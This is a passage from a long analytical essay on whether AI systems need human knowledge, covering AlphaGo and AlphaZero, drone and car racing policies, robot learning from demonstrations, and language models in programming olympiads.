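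On the usual Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A difference of 1,200 points gives an expected score of 0.999. If the measured gains carried over to the match, the new network design alone could have produced a score close to 100–0, whatever data the program had learned from. The gains may not carry over exactly, because the four networks played each other at five seconds a move, and games between related programs can inflate their ratings. Still, the match score does not isolate the effect of human data.

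### AlphaGo Master, a closer test

AlphaGo Master is a better comparison for AlphaGo Zero because the two programs shared a learning algorithm, type of network and search method. Master also used human games, handcrafted features and the rollouts from AlphaGo Lee. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

DeepMind tested Master against a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which had 40 residual blocks instead of 20 and had trained for 40 days on 29 million games. In a tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858, a 327-point gap that implies AlphaGo Zero should win about 87 per cent of the time. AlphaGo Zero also won a separate match by 89 games to 11 with two hours per player, so its advantage did not depend on playing fast.

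It is harder to establish whether Master and AlphaGo Zero matched in size and training time, because Silver and colleagues don't give Master's network depth or how long it trained. If Master had 20 blocks, some or all of the 327 points could have come from AlphaGo Zero's larger network. According to a footnote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, both programs ultimately trained for about 100 times as long as an eight-hour stretch of AlphaZero's training. This is the only clue about time, and it suggests that their training times were broadly similar, but it doesn't indicate Master's size.

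Accounts differ on what Master learned from. Andy Okun, reporting on a talk that Silver gave in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, wrote that Master had trained entirely on games that earlier versions of AlphaGo had played against themselves. According to the later paper, which is the better authority, Master's training began with human data. Human games would have had some influence on Master in either case, because those earlier versions had also started from human games.

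Silver and Hassabis said AlphaGo Zero was strong because it was no longer "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match with Master supports the more modest conclusion that a larger untaught program could overcome any advantage Master got from human games, features and rollouts. These may also have weakened Master, but finding out how much would require training a Master-style program with 40 blocks for 40 days. DeepMind had no plans to do so. Silver said that AlphaGo was retired and that its people and hardware had moved to other projects.

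Master also shows that a program that learns from people can surpass them. It began by copying human players, and reinforcement learning then enabled it to beat the best of them 60 times in a row. If starting from human play limited Master at all, the limit was far above the level of the players it copied.

### What AlphaGo Zero found, and when

AlphaGo Zero's training games initially resemble a human student's progress. After three hours it was capturing stones greedily, as beginners do. After 19 hours its play took account of which groups would live or die and how stones influence distant parts of the board. By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles going on at once. Silver recalled that it tried many openings during training, including a terrible first move in the extreme corner, and that even late on it tried an unusual opening point before returning to a normal one.

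The best-known discovery is the previously unknown corner variation. Silver and colleagues tracked how often each corner sequence appeared in self-play, which measures only the program's preference. They did not test whether a strong player won more often with the new variation than with the old one, so the evidence that the new one was better is that an extremely strong program kept choosing it. Silver also mentioned that professionals were by then sometimes playing AlphaGo's corner sequences, which at least suggests that they thought the sequences were worth trying.

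AlphaGo Zero learned ladders oddly late in its training, when the rest of its play was already sophisticated. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. The fleeing group has only one way to escape each time. If it reaches a stone of its own color at the far side, it gets away and the chaser's position is badly weakened. Human beginners learn ladders early because each move is forced and they can trace the zigzag with a finger.

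The delay in learning ladders probably arose because the network detects local patterns, and a local pattern doesn't show a stone fifteen points away. Search can follow a ladder, but it must go dozens of moves deep without straying from the sequence. Silver said that in the games his team had analysed, the fully trained program read every meaningful ladder correctly.

### An independent replication

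DeepMind did not release AlphaGo's code, so its claims depended at first on its own account. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the AlphaZero method for Go at Facebook in *ELF OpenGo* and published the code, the trained models and 20 million self-play games. Their program reached superhuman strength after nine days on 2,000 graphics processors, and training took 16 days in total.

The evidence that the final model is superhuman is slightly indirect, because an earlier prototype played the games against professionals. It won all 20 against four players ranked between third and thirtieth in the world, taking about 50 seconds a move while the players had no time limit. The team had changed the code while training the prototype, so nobody can reproduce it. The final model came from a clean run and was about 150 Elo points stronger.

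Tian and colleagues also recorded how often their network agreed with professionals' moves. Agreement rose quickly to about 46 per cent and levelled off at around 125,000 training steps, less than a tenth of the way through. The program kept improving long after that and matched the prototype at roughly a million steps. So for most of its training, what it learned did not make it play more like a professional. This result, from a different laboratory, fits the earlier finding that the better predictor of human moves was the weaker player.

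The replication's results on ladders were less encouraging. The researchers collected 100 ladder positions and tested the network on them throughout training. Its performance fluctuated, dropping each time they lowered the learning rate (the size of the training adjustments) and then recovering, but the program never fully mastered them. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations a move reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them. In some of the prototype's games, the professionals gained an advantage from weaknesses of this kind but later lost it. Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorises particular ladders because its design gives it no good way to represent the general idea.

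Ladders would have been easy to teach. The first AlphaGo's handcrafted inputs included the results of ladder searches, and some later Go programs have used such inputs again. Telling a program whether a ladder works is also fairly safe by the standard of the previous section, since it is a fact about the position and the program still decides whether to play the ladder. Without this information, a self-taught program may need millions of games to find what a person can explain in a minute, and may still have gaps that an opponent can exploit.

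### Chess and shogi

With AlphaZero, DeepMind tried to show that AlphaGo Zero's method would also work in chess and shogi. Go suits the network's design because its rules treat every part of the board alike. In chess, pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in a move. AlphaZero dropped the rotated and reflected board positions that AlphaGo Zero had used. It kept the same settings for all three games, except that the exploration noise was adjusted to the number of legal moves.

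AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish and 100 of shogi against Elmo. Both opponents were recent computer champions that judged positions with features and weights experts had refined over many years. AlphaZero also played 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
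| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. Generating those games on one chip would have taken more than two years.

Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000, nearly 900 times fewer, so AlphaZero had to compensate by choosing better which lines to follow. But the match compared whole systems that differed in how they judged positions, how they searched and what hardware they ran on. A fixed minute per move also prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions. The score therefore doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from learning its own chess.

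During self-play, AlphaZero found, and often played, all 12 of the openings most common in a large online database of human games. By the distinction drawn earlier, these discoveries were new only to the system. They are also a rough check on the human tradition, because AlphaZero's openings largely matched those of grandmasters even though it wasn't trained on human games. DeepMind then had AlphaZero play Stockfish 100 times from each of the 12 openings. It won 290 of the 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24. As far as one can tell, these openings would have been decent guidance if a designer had supplied them at the start.

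### Stockfish replaces its hand-written judgement

In 2020, switching to a learned network let Stockfish overtake Leela. This provided a cleaner comparison than the match had, because Stockfish kept its hand-built search.

A large network like AlphaZero's would have slowed Stockfish's search so much that the slowdown outweighed the benefit of the network's better evaluations. Stockfish instead adopted a faster design from computer shogi. A move changes the position of only one or two pieces, so most of the results from the network's first layer stay the same. The program stores these results and recalculates only those the move affected, which makes the network fast enough to run millions of times a second on an ordinary processor.

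The network's early training data included scores from Stockfish's own searches, which at that time used the hand-written evaluation that the network would replace. This could work because a search that looks many moves ahead produces a better score than the evaluation alone, and the network learned to approximate the search's score without searching. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search for much the same reason.

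People had spent decades refining both the evaluation and the search, but only the evaluation was replaced with a learned version. Evaluating a position means weighing many small, interacting considerations, which experts do well but can't easily write down. Much of the search is bookkeeping and logic for identifying lines that can no longer affect the choice of move, and programmers understood both precisely.

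### What people learned from the programs

Two studies looked at whether human players could learn from the strategies these programs found. If the strategies had been merely peculiar, people would have had little use for them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that people might not have. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguished the line AlphaZero chose from worse alternatives, and kept only the concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept counted as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero played better on new positions after training on examples of it, and as novel if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

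Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and tried again on positions they had not seen. All four did better the second time, though the sample was very small and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters had little left to learn from ordinary instruction, but they improved from seeing examples, without anyone explaining the concepts in words.

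Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, worked on a much larger scale, analysing more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after the human's choice with the chance after the program's own choice, simulating 58 billion game patterns in total. They also recorded whether each move departed from all earlier games.

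The quality of professional play improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves became more common and more closely associated with good play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. The timing supports this, although a historical comparison can't rule out other causes. The measure is also biased, because a program judged the moves, and a professional who memorised the openings that programs play most would score well. Some of the measured improvement probably comes from players imitating programs.

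## Do robots do better when they are not told how?

No simulator reproduces the physical world exactly, so a plan that works in simulation may crash a real robot. Engineers usually handle this by dividing a task into fixed stages, with one program planning a path and another keeping the robot close to it. Drone racing has provided an unusually direct test of whether this division limits how well a robot performs.

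In a drone race, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flies through gates in a set order as fast as it can. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Song, Romero and colleagues compared planned flight with reinforcement learning, then ran two further experiments to find out why the results differed.

### Following a path or heading for the gates

In the standard design, a planner uses a mathematical model of the drone to calculate the fastest possible flight through the gates. The result is a timetable of where the drone should be at each moment, how it should tilt and how fast it should be moving. The calculation takes hours, so it has to happen before the race. During the flight, a second program predicts the next short stretch of motion and works out which commands would keep the drone closest to the timetable. It sends the first of these commands and then starts again from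 the drone's new position. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Here it minimises the cost

Σ ( ‖x_k − x_ref,k‖_Q + ‖u_k − u_ref,k‖_R )

where x_k is the drone's predicted state at step *k*, u_k is the command, "ref" marks the planned values, and Q and R set how heavily each kind of deviation counts.

This cost function includes neither the gates nor the lap time. If a drone flying at 20 metres a second falls a tenth of a second behind the plan, it is 2 metres from its planned position. The controller then tries to catch up and may cut a corner, even if the drone was in a good position to pass the next gate. The fastest plan also uses all the available thrust, which leaves almost nothing for corrections.

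A looser design, *contouring control*, keeps the planned line but drops the timetable. It rewards progress along the line and penalises distance from it, so the drone can run late without a penalty but still has to stay near the line.

The reinforcement learning policy had no planned line at all. At each step it earned

‖g − p_{k−1}‖ − ‖g − p_k‖ − 0.01‖ω_k‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, p_{k−1} and p_k are the drone's previous and current positions, and ω_k is its rate of rotation. A drone that gets 0.2 metres closer to the gate while rotating at 5 radians a second earns 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. A crash cost 10 points and finishing earned 10. Moving away from a gate loses as much as moving towards it gains, so the policy couldn't collect reward by going in circles, as the simulated bicycle described earlier did.

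### Lap times and crashes

Song and his co-authors tested the three designs in a simulator with the simple physics the designs relied on, in a second simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. In simulation, each design flew from 50 random starting positions.

| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% finished | 5.03 s, 76% finished | 5.14 s, 100% finished |
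| Realistic simulator | 0% finished | 5.34 s, 20% finished | 5.26 s, 100% finished |
| Real drone | 0% finished | 5.54 s, 50% finished | 5.35 s, 85% finished |

Tracking was the fastest design in the simple simulator, but it finished fewer than half its runs because the tests included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag. The learned policy was 0.22 seconds slower but finished every time, and it became the fastest and most reliable of the three when the physics no longer matched the model. On the real drone, tracking caused a crash immediately after launch.

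Planned flight can work on a real drone if the drone flies more slowly. In earlier work, a team that included two of the same researchers planned with less thrust than the drone could deliver. The drone finished every run, but its lap time was 6.12 seconds. Someone who needs every flight to succeed might reasonably choose this method over a policy that takes 5.35 seconds and fails 15 per cent of the time.

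These results alone don't show that the planned path caused the difference. Reinforcement learning may be better at finding good controls. The policy could also train on varied physics, with thrust and drag changing between simulated flights, while the two planned designs worked from one fixed model.

### Was it the learner or the objective?

The researchers tested whether reinforcement learning was the better optimiser by training a policy to follow the planned trajectory, with the same cost function and weights as the controller. The policy followed the trajectory less closely than the controller did in both simulators. It could still fly the course in about 4.9 seconds under the simple physics but, like the controller, it did badly under the realistic physics. So reinforcement learning had no advantage when it had to follow the same path.

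In the second experiment, the researchers kept the learning algorithm the same and changed the objective. They trained one policy to follow the trajectory and the other to make progress through the gates, without varying the physics for either. Both flew well in the simple simulator. In the realistic one, the trajectory policy failed, while the gate policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low. The gate policy had learned to fly nearer the centre of each gate, which left more room for error.

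Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it had a better objective, and the two experiments support this well. Using the path hurt performance whether it was part of the controller's design or only part of the learner's reward. It also limited how the controller could respond, much like the restricted sets of policies discussed earlier.

The evidence has two gaps. The second experiment changed more than the path, because the gate objective includes a penalty for crashing and the tracking objective doesn't. That penalty may account for some of the extra room the policy left at the gates. The conventional controller also wasn't tested with the gate objective, because standard optimal control methods can't handle an objective of that form. Reinforcement learning therefore did have an advantage as a method, though not the one the researchers first tested. It could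 work directly on a goal that someone had to simplify for the conventional controller.

### What people still supplied

The gate reward is itself advice, since it encourages the drone to reduce its straight-line distance to the next gate, which is usually but not always good. On one track, two gates stand one above the other, and the drone has to fly on past the upper gate before it can loop back through the lower one. It briefly moves away from its target and loses reward, but the policy learned the manoeuvre anyway.

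People also built the simulator, measured the real drone's response delay and chose which physical quantities to vary. They gave the policy the positions of the corners of the next two gates, and a separate low-level controller carried out its commands for thrust and rotation. They chose where training flights began, too. Most early flights ended in a crash, so a drone that always started at the beginning would rarely have reached the later gates. The researchers therefore started flights at points between all the gates, and later reused positions the policy had already reached successfully. Most of this is knowledge about drones and training, and little of it concerns how to fly the course.

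With a more powerful drone, the policy completed all 15 of its test laps on one track and reached 108 kilometres an hour. It then raced three professional pilots, including the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion. The pilots had a week to practise, while the policy had trained in simulation for ten minutes. The policy set the fastest laps, and its times varied less than theirs.

It flew a shorter path than the pilots and passed closer to the edges of the gates. But motion-capture cameras gave it almost perfect information about its position, and it reacted with less delay than a person. A pilot without those advantages might have been right to leave more room. Learned policies can also win such races without the cameras. In a companion project, a system called Swift used only the sensors on the drone and beat champion pilots (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026, *Race to Recovery*).

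### Demonstrators who are slower than the robot

The question takes a different form for robot arms, because people often teach them by remote control, or *teleoperation*. A joystick may move the arm along only one axis at a time, so the arm moves sideways, stops and then moves down. A robot that imitates these demonstrations learns the pauses as well as the task.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, used demonstrations to learn what counts as progress, ignoring the demonstrator's actions. They trained a network to score each state by how soon the demonstrator reached the goal from it. If the score is multiplied by 0.95 for each step before the goal, the goal scores 1 and a state ten steps earlier scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The robot's reward for a move is the resulting rise in the score, and the robot can find its own way to raise it.

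Earlier versions of this method gave low scores to any state the demonstrator hadn't visited, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues added a way to estimate scores for the unfamiliar states that the robot passes through between two familiar ones. The method phases in these estimates gradually, because without that precaution the robot relied on poor early estimates and failed to learn one of the tasks.

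In a simple grid world, the demonstrator could move in only four directions and took 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally, so its shortest route was 24 steps. The new method averaged 25.2 steps, and every other method tested needed more than 32. In a simulated maze, demonstrators limited to a tenth of the robot's acceleration took 264 steps on average, and the new method took about 103. The older progress-scoring method took 113, so nearly all of the gain there came from rewarding progress instead of copying the demonstrator.

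The team also tested a real robot arm, which had to pick up a cube and lift it slightly. A policy trained to imitate people took 100 seconds, and the new method took 12. The paper calls this ten times faster, but it is closer to eight, and the paper doesn't report how many trials the times come from. This comparison doesn't show whether the new method is faster than the people who were imitated.

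The demonstrators in these tests knew what to do but didn't have the means to do it quickly, so the robot improved on them mostly in speed. It still needed demonstrations to learn where the goal was. The method also needs a task with a clear end state, which many useful jobs don't have.

### Tasks that people cannot demonstrate

Some tasks are so hard to do by remote control that a robot has almost no successful demonstrations to imitate, and in these cases adding restrictions can help. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three such tasks in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*: carrying a plate of eight round tomatoes, passing a marker from one hand to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. Ordinary remote control succeeded at most once in ten attempts.

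Their solution was to filter the operator's commands through a program that blocks or softens dangerous ones, such as tilting the plate too far. A coding agent (a language model that writes and revises software) wrote the filter from a description of the task and the existing control code, then revised it using recordings of successful and failed attempts. With the best filters, operators succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent of attempts. Policies trained by imitation on the resulting data succeeded in 60 to 70 per cent, with the filters still active.

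The restrictions helped because they mostly ruled out mistakes, but the first versions also ruled out useful movements. In the marker task, the initial filter slowed the arm so much that it interfered with the operator, and the agent had to loosen the filter. In nine of the next ten attempts, the robot got the marker upright and then knocked it over while letting go. The agent then added a slow, controlled release, which was in neither the original filter nor the one experts had coded by hand. It is hard to say how much of this counts as taught strategy, since a language model wrote most of it, but the robot clearly did better with more instructions about how to move.

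### Dexterity from varied starting points

A robot can also learn a difficult task without demonstrations if it starts practising in the right places. A robot arm that always starts far from a table leg will almost never pick it up, carry it to a hole and screw it in by chance, so it rarely earns the reward for success. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) therefore started simulated attempts from points throughout the task.

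Their method, OmniReset, uses four kinds of starting state:

- The gripper is somewhere in the workspace and the object is on the table.
- The gripper is next to the object, at a slight offset from one of 1,000 possible grasps.
- The gripper already holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, where the simulator has knocked it loose with small random forces.

Training draws from these at random. The robot first learns to finish from near the goal and then gradually succeeds from farther away, although nobody arranged the attempts in that order. The reward has the same form for every task. It increases when the robot succeeds, moves the object towards the goal or keeps the gripper near the object, and decreases when the robot moves jerkily or unsafely.

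The policies used different methods for different tasks. To insert a drawer, the robot flipped it over repeatedly and pushed it into the cabinet, without ever gripping it firmly. With the table leg, it pressed the leg against the table to get a better grip before screwing it in. The starting states for both tasks included firm grasps, but the drawer policy did not use them.

In simulation, OmniReset succeeded about 95 per cent of the time at inserting a peg, 94 per cent at screwing in a leg and 90 per cent at inserting a drawer. The researchers compared it with three methods that each used 100 successful demonstrations. These made some progress when the object started in one small area but struggled when it could start anywhere in an area 300 times larger.

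This is good evidence for varied starting points and weaker evidence against demonstrations. None of the three rival methods combined demonstrations with OmniReset's starting states, so the experiment can't show whether demonstrations would have helped or harmed OmniReset. Yin and colleagues expect that demonstrations would speed up learning. People still supplied the object, the goal, the workspace and a tool for finding grasps, and the four kinds of starting state reflect a human idea of what handling an object involves.

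The real robot had to work from camera images, while the simulated policy knew the exact position of every object. The researchers therefore recorded 80,000 simulated runs and trained a second policy to imitate the first from images. On real hardware, the second policy succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the peg, 56 per cent with the leg and 15 per cent with the drawer. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2 per cent of the time on each. The amounts of data are too different for this to be a fair test of human teaching against machine teaching. The peg result also depended heavily on retrying, since the policy succeeded on its first try only 22 per cent of the time.

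### Cars at the limit of grip

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically win in car racing, where, as in drone racing, a small error near the limit can end the run. According to *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025), controllers based on planning and optimisation had consistently outperformed learned policies in real-world car racing before 2025. One earlier team could get a fast learned policy only by building on a conventional controller, and it was still slower than the planners.

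Czechmanowski and colleagues trained a policy to drive a one-eighth-scale car by rewarding it for progress along the track and penalising it for leaving the track. On a 17-metre track, its fastest lap was 0.078 seconds quicker than that of a strong model predictive controller and 0.286 seconds quicker than that of a driver who had placed fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars. These margins come from one track and one driver, and the driver controlled the motor differently from the policy.

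People contributed to this result mainly through the simulator. An expert drove the car for 36 minutes, and the team used the recordings to adjust the simulated tyres and motors until they behaved like the real ones. The policy never imitated the driving. This fits Brooks's argument that human knowledge often moves to another part of the process, though here it was knowledge of how the car responds, not of how to race it. Varying the simulated physics made the policy safer but slower, because it had to drive in a way that worked for every version of the car.

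Ilie, Cabral and Givigi used a similar reward to train a simulated racing car on a slippery track. They did not tell the car to drift (let its tyres slide while keeping control), but it learned to do so because drifting was the quickest way round the corners. They then trained the same policy to recover a car that had gone out of control on a straight road, and tested it from 294 starting states.

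| Controller | Recoveries out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Conventional path follower | 38 |
| Model predictive controller | 43 |
| Policy trained only on recovery | 94 |
| Policy trained only on racing | 95 |
| Policy trained on racing, then recovery | 109 |

The policy that had only raced did as well as the one trained for recovery. A recovery policy trained on a wider range of starting states did slightly worse, with 87, so variety alone didn't explain the benefit of racing. The car did best when it first practised a related task that people had chosen, instead of training directly for the final goal. Longer training may also have helped, since the best policy had 120 million steps of racing before its 50 million steps of recovery.

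On a real one-tenth-scale car, the combined policy recovered in all 30 runs from an easy starting state, 28 of 29 from a medium one and 15 of 30 from a hard one. The conventional path follower recovered in 21, 4 and 0 runs out of 30, respectively. The path follower was at a serious disadvantage because it could steer but not change speed. Ilie and colleagues don't claim that their policy beats the best conventional controllers that can drift.

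A policy can learn this kind of driving even if it starts from demonstrations. In *At the Limit*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to drift in circles and figures of eight. Some policies started from nothing and others from expert demonstrations, and all were then trained with reinforcement learning. Both approaches produced effective control.

### Imitation first, reinforcement learning afterwards

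Robot developers can use the same combination for handling objects. Imitation provides a policy that sometimes works, and reinforcement learning improves it. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports results on four real tasks, with 40 to 200 demonstrations for each. After supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, the model succeeded 43.4 per cent of the time on average. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, then raised the success rate to 75.1 per cent. The best competing system, a robot model called π0.5, reached 61.4 per cent.

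The rise from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent is a large improvement over imitation, but it doesn't show that the robot surpassed its demonstrators. It could come entirely from correcting errors the robot made while copying people, even if the robot never became faster or more reliable than they were. Showing an advantage over the demonstrators would require comparing the robot with the same people doing the same tasks through the same controls. Success rates are also a poor way to look for such an advantage, because people usually discard failed demonstrations, so all the remaining ones are successes. Speed would be more informative, and the clearest measurement of it in the work described here is still the simulated maze, where the robot needed about 103 steps and its demonstrators 264.

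## Do language models need problem-solving procedures designed by people?

Programming contests are a good test of whether a test-time strategy designed by people helps a language model, because each program's score depends only on how it performs on hidden tests. Results from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, are mixed. OpenAI built an elaborate procedure for the 2024 contest, but its next model did better without it. In 2026, a team used another elaborate procedure with Nvidia models and outscored every human contestant.

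The IOI sets six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks, which are versions with different limits on the input, and contestants keep their best score on each subtask. They may submit at most 50 programs per problem.

### Choosing 50 programs out of 10,000

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, the company's system for IOI 2024. It was based on o1, a language model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to reason at length before answering. OpenAI gave the model further RL on hard programming problems, and people then designed a test-time strategy for it:

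1. Split each problem into its subtasks, with a separate copy of the problem statement for each one.
2. Sample 10,000 programs for each subtask. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10,000 as the number for each problem.)
3. Have the model write code that generates random test inputs and code that checks whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. Keep 256 inputs that at least 75 per cent of the checkers accept.
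4. Run the programs on these inputs and group together those whose outputs all match.
5. Rank the groups by the average score of their programs. The score combines a learned estimate of quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and failures on the contest's public tests. A group also loses points each time the system submits a program from it.
6. Submit up to 50 programs, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down and choosing the best program from the best group.

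Grouping programs by output makes sense because correct programs produce the same outputs, while incorrect ones often fail in different ways. OpenAI set the penalty weights by simulating submissions on problems from earlier years.

The company also tested its models in simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
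|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 | 156 (random choice) |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The procedure raised the Codeforces rating by 407 points, but 285 of these came from simply rejecting programs that failed the public tests, and the other 122 came from the rest of the procedure.

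At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362.14 without any selection, just above the gold medal threshold. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, and the difficulty was in finding them. Choosing submissions at random scored 206 points lower, and the designed selection procedure closed only a little over a quarter of that gap.

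### What o3 did instead

OpenAI dropped almost all of this for o3, its next reasoning model. The model received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs for it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

During training, o3 learned to check its own work. Contest programs have to be fast, and fast algorithms are easy to get wrong, so o3 often wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility. It then compared the two programs' answers on small inputs, which in one example were random strings of at most four letters. OpenAI says this strategy emerged from RL and partly reproduces the procedure people had designed for o1-ioi.

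The timing of the check may explain some of its value. The designed procedure tested programs after the model had finished them, so it could only choose among them. A model that finds a disagreement while it is still working can fix the mistake. But o1-ioi could also run and revise its code as it worked, so this difference is only partial.

A procedure that only selects among a model's programs can't score more points than those programs can earn. For o1-ioi, that limit was about 362 points, so even perfect selection would probably have left it behind o3. The limit came from what the model could write, and the designed procedure helped the system get closer to it.

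OpenAI concludes that o3's learned techniques eliminated the need for the old procedure. The results don't quite establish this, because o3 also had more RL training. The version that attempted the IOI problems was newer than the one tested on Codeforces and had trained on more recent data, although OpenAI says that this data predates the contest and that a search found none of the problems in it. People still chose the rule for picking 50 programs. Most importantly, the paper reports no test of o3 with the old procedure, so nobody knows whether clustering and ranking would have raised its score above 395.64.

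OpenAI continued in the same direction at the 2025 IOI, where its system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder reported that the system used general-purpose models that nobody had trained specifically for the contest, with another model and a basic rule selecting the submissions. A few weeks later, OpenAI entered the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which is for university teams. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the company used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". Two models wrote programs and one of them chose which to submit. The system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. People still designed this procedure, though it was very simple.

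### A procedure that learns from its score

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) went back to a more detailed procedure, which they call GenCorrect. Its main advance on o1-ioi's procedure is showing the model how earlier programs scored. It runs for up to five rounds.

In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and GenCorrect discards those that don't compile or are obviously incomplete. It then looks for ten that differ from one another. It starts with the program that looks most complete and repeatedly adds the program *c* with the highest value of

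min over *z* in *C* of [1 − sim(*c*, *z*)]

Here *C* is the set of programs chosen so far, and sim measures how much code two programs share. The formula finds the program least like its closest match in *C*. Each remaining program is grouped with the chosen program it most resembles, and the most complete program in each of the ten groups goes to the contest's judge.

The judge returns a score for each subtask. In the next round, the model receives the problem again, along with the best score so far on each subtask and a few of the earlier programs. The prompt instructs it to pick one subtask that still has points available and allows it to discard the earlier programs and start over.

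Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. In the first round, one program solves only the first subtask and another solves only the second. The system then has 50 points, because its best scores on each subtask are added together, and it can use the second round to work on the third. Five rounds of ten programs use all 50 submissions allowed.

GenCorrect lets the model choose which subtask to work on, a decision that o1-ioi's designers had made for it. Partly for this reason, GenCorrect needs far fewer programs than o1-ioi, about 1,000 per problem.

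### The 2026 olympiad

For IOI 2026, the team adapted GenCorrect and its larger model, Ultra-CC, to the contest. It fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from a stronger teacher model and raised the number of programs in the last round to 1,000. It chose among these with a procedure close to the one OpenAI had stopped using. The model wrote generators and checkers for test inputs, the system ran every program on 100 valid inputs, and a script the model had written ranked the results.

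The team also stored the model's parameters less precisely, which made it run 3.7 times as fast but cut its score from a single attempt on the previous year's problems from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent. They evidently thought their procedure could make better use of many slightly worse attempts than of fewer good ones.

The system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27 and the gold threshold was 361.12. It ran during the contest, before the problems were public, with the same time and submission limits as the contestants and no internet access. But it was not an official entrant, the IOI did not supervise the run, and the system ran on as many as 760 graphics processors. Ficek and colleagues say that the system and the contestants did not have equal resources.

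They later ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls inside that range, so the special last round may have added little or nothing. All these runs used some version of GenCorrect, so they can't show how well the model would have done with a much simpler procedure.

### Where the points came from

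The team's results on IOI 2025 show more clearly what each stage contributed. Its smaller model, Nano-CC, started at 130 points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on worked examples, raised the score to 280, and RL raised it to 291. With GenCorrect, the model scored 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3.

The last increase is inflated because the first three scores use a single program per problem, while the last uses 50 submissions. The trained model would get 461 if the judge scored 200 independent programs per problem and kept the best result on each subtask. GenCorrect scored slightly higher than that with 50 submissions, although it generated more programs in total.

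Ultra-CC, the stronger model, gained more from GenCorrect than Nano-CC did in these tests. Between the first round and the fifth, Ultra-CC's score rose from 343.9 to 502.0, while Nano-CC's rose from 360.6 to 468.2. If stronger models needed designed procedures less, Ultra-CC would be expected to gain less. This is only one pair of models, and their training also differed, but it is a reason not to assume that better models will no longer need any designed procedures.

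The team also tried RL without the worked examples. Over 30 training steps, this raised the score of Nano-CC's starting model from 21.7 to 24.9 per cent of the available points. The same number of RL steps raised the fully fine-tuned version from 46.7 to 48.7 per cent.

One reason for the slow start is probably the training method. For each problem, the model made 16 attempts and earned a reward only for full marks. The method learns by comparing those attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem where they all succeed or all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of getting a useful mixture is

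1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

At *p* = 0.01 this is about 15 per cent, and at *p* = 0.2 it is about 97 per cent. Worked examples can raise *p* from the first value to the second, which is the head-start effect in Liu's formula, discussed earlier.

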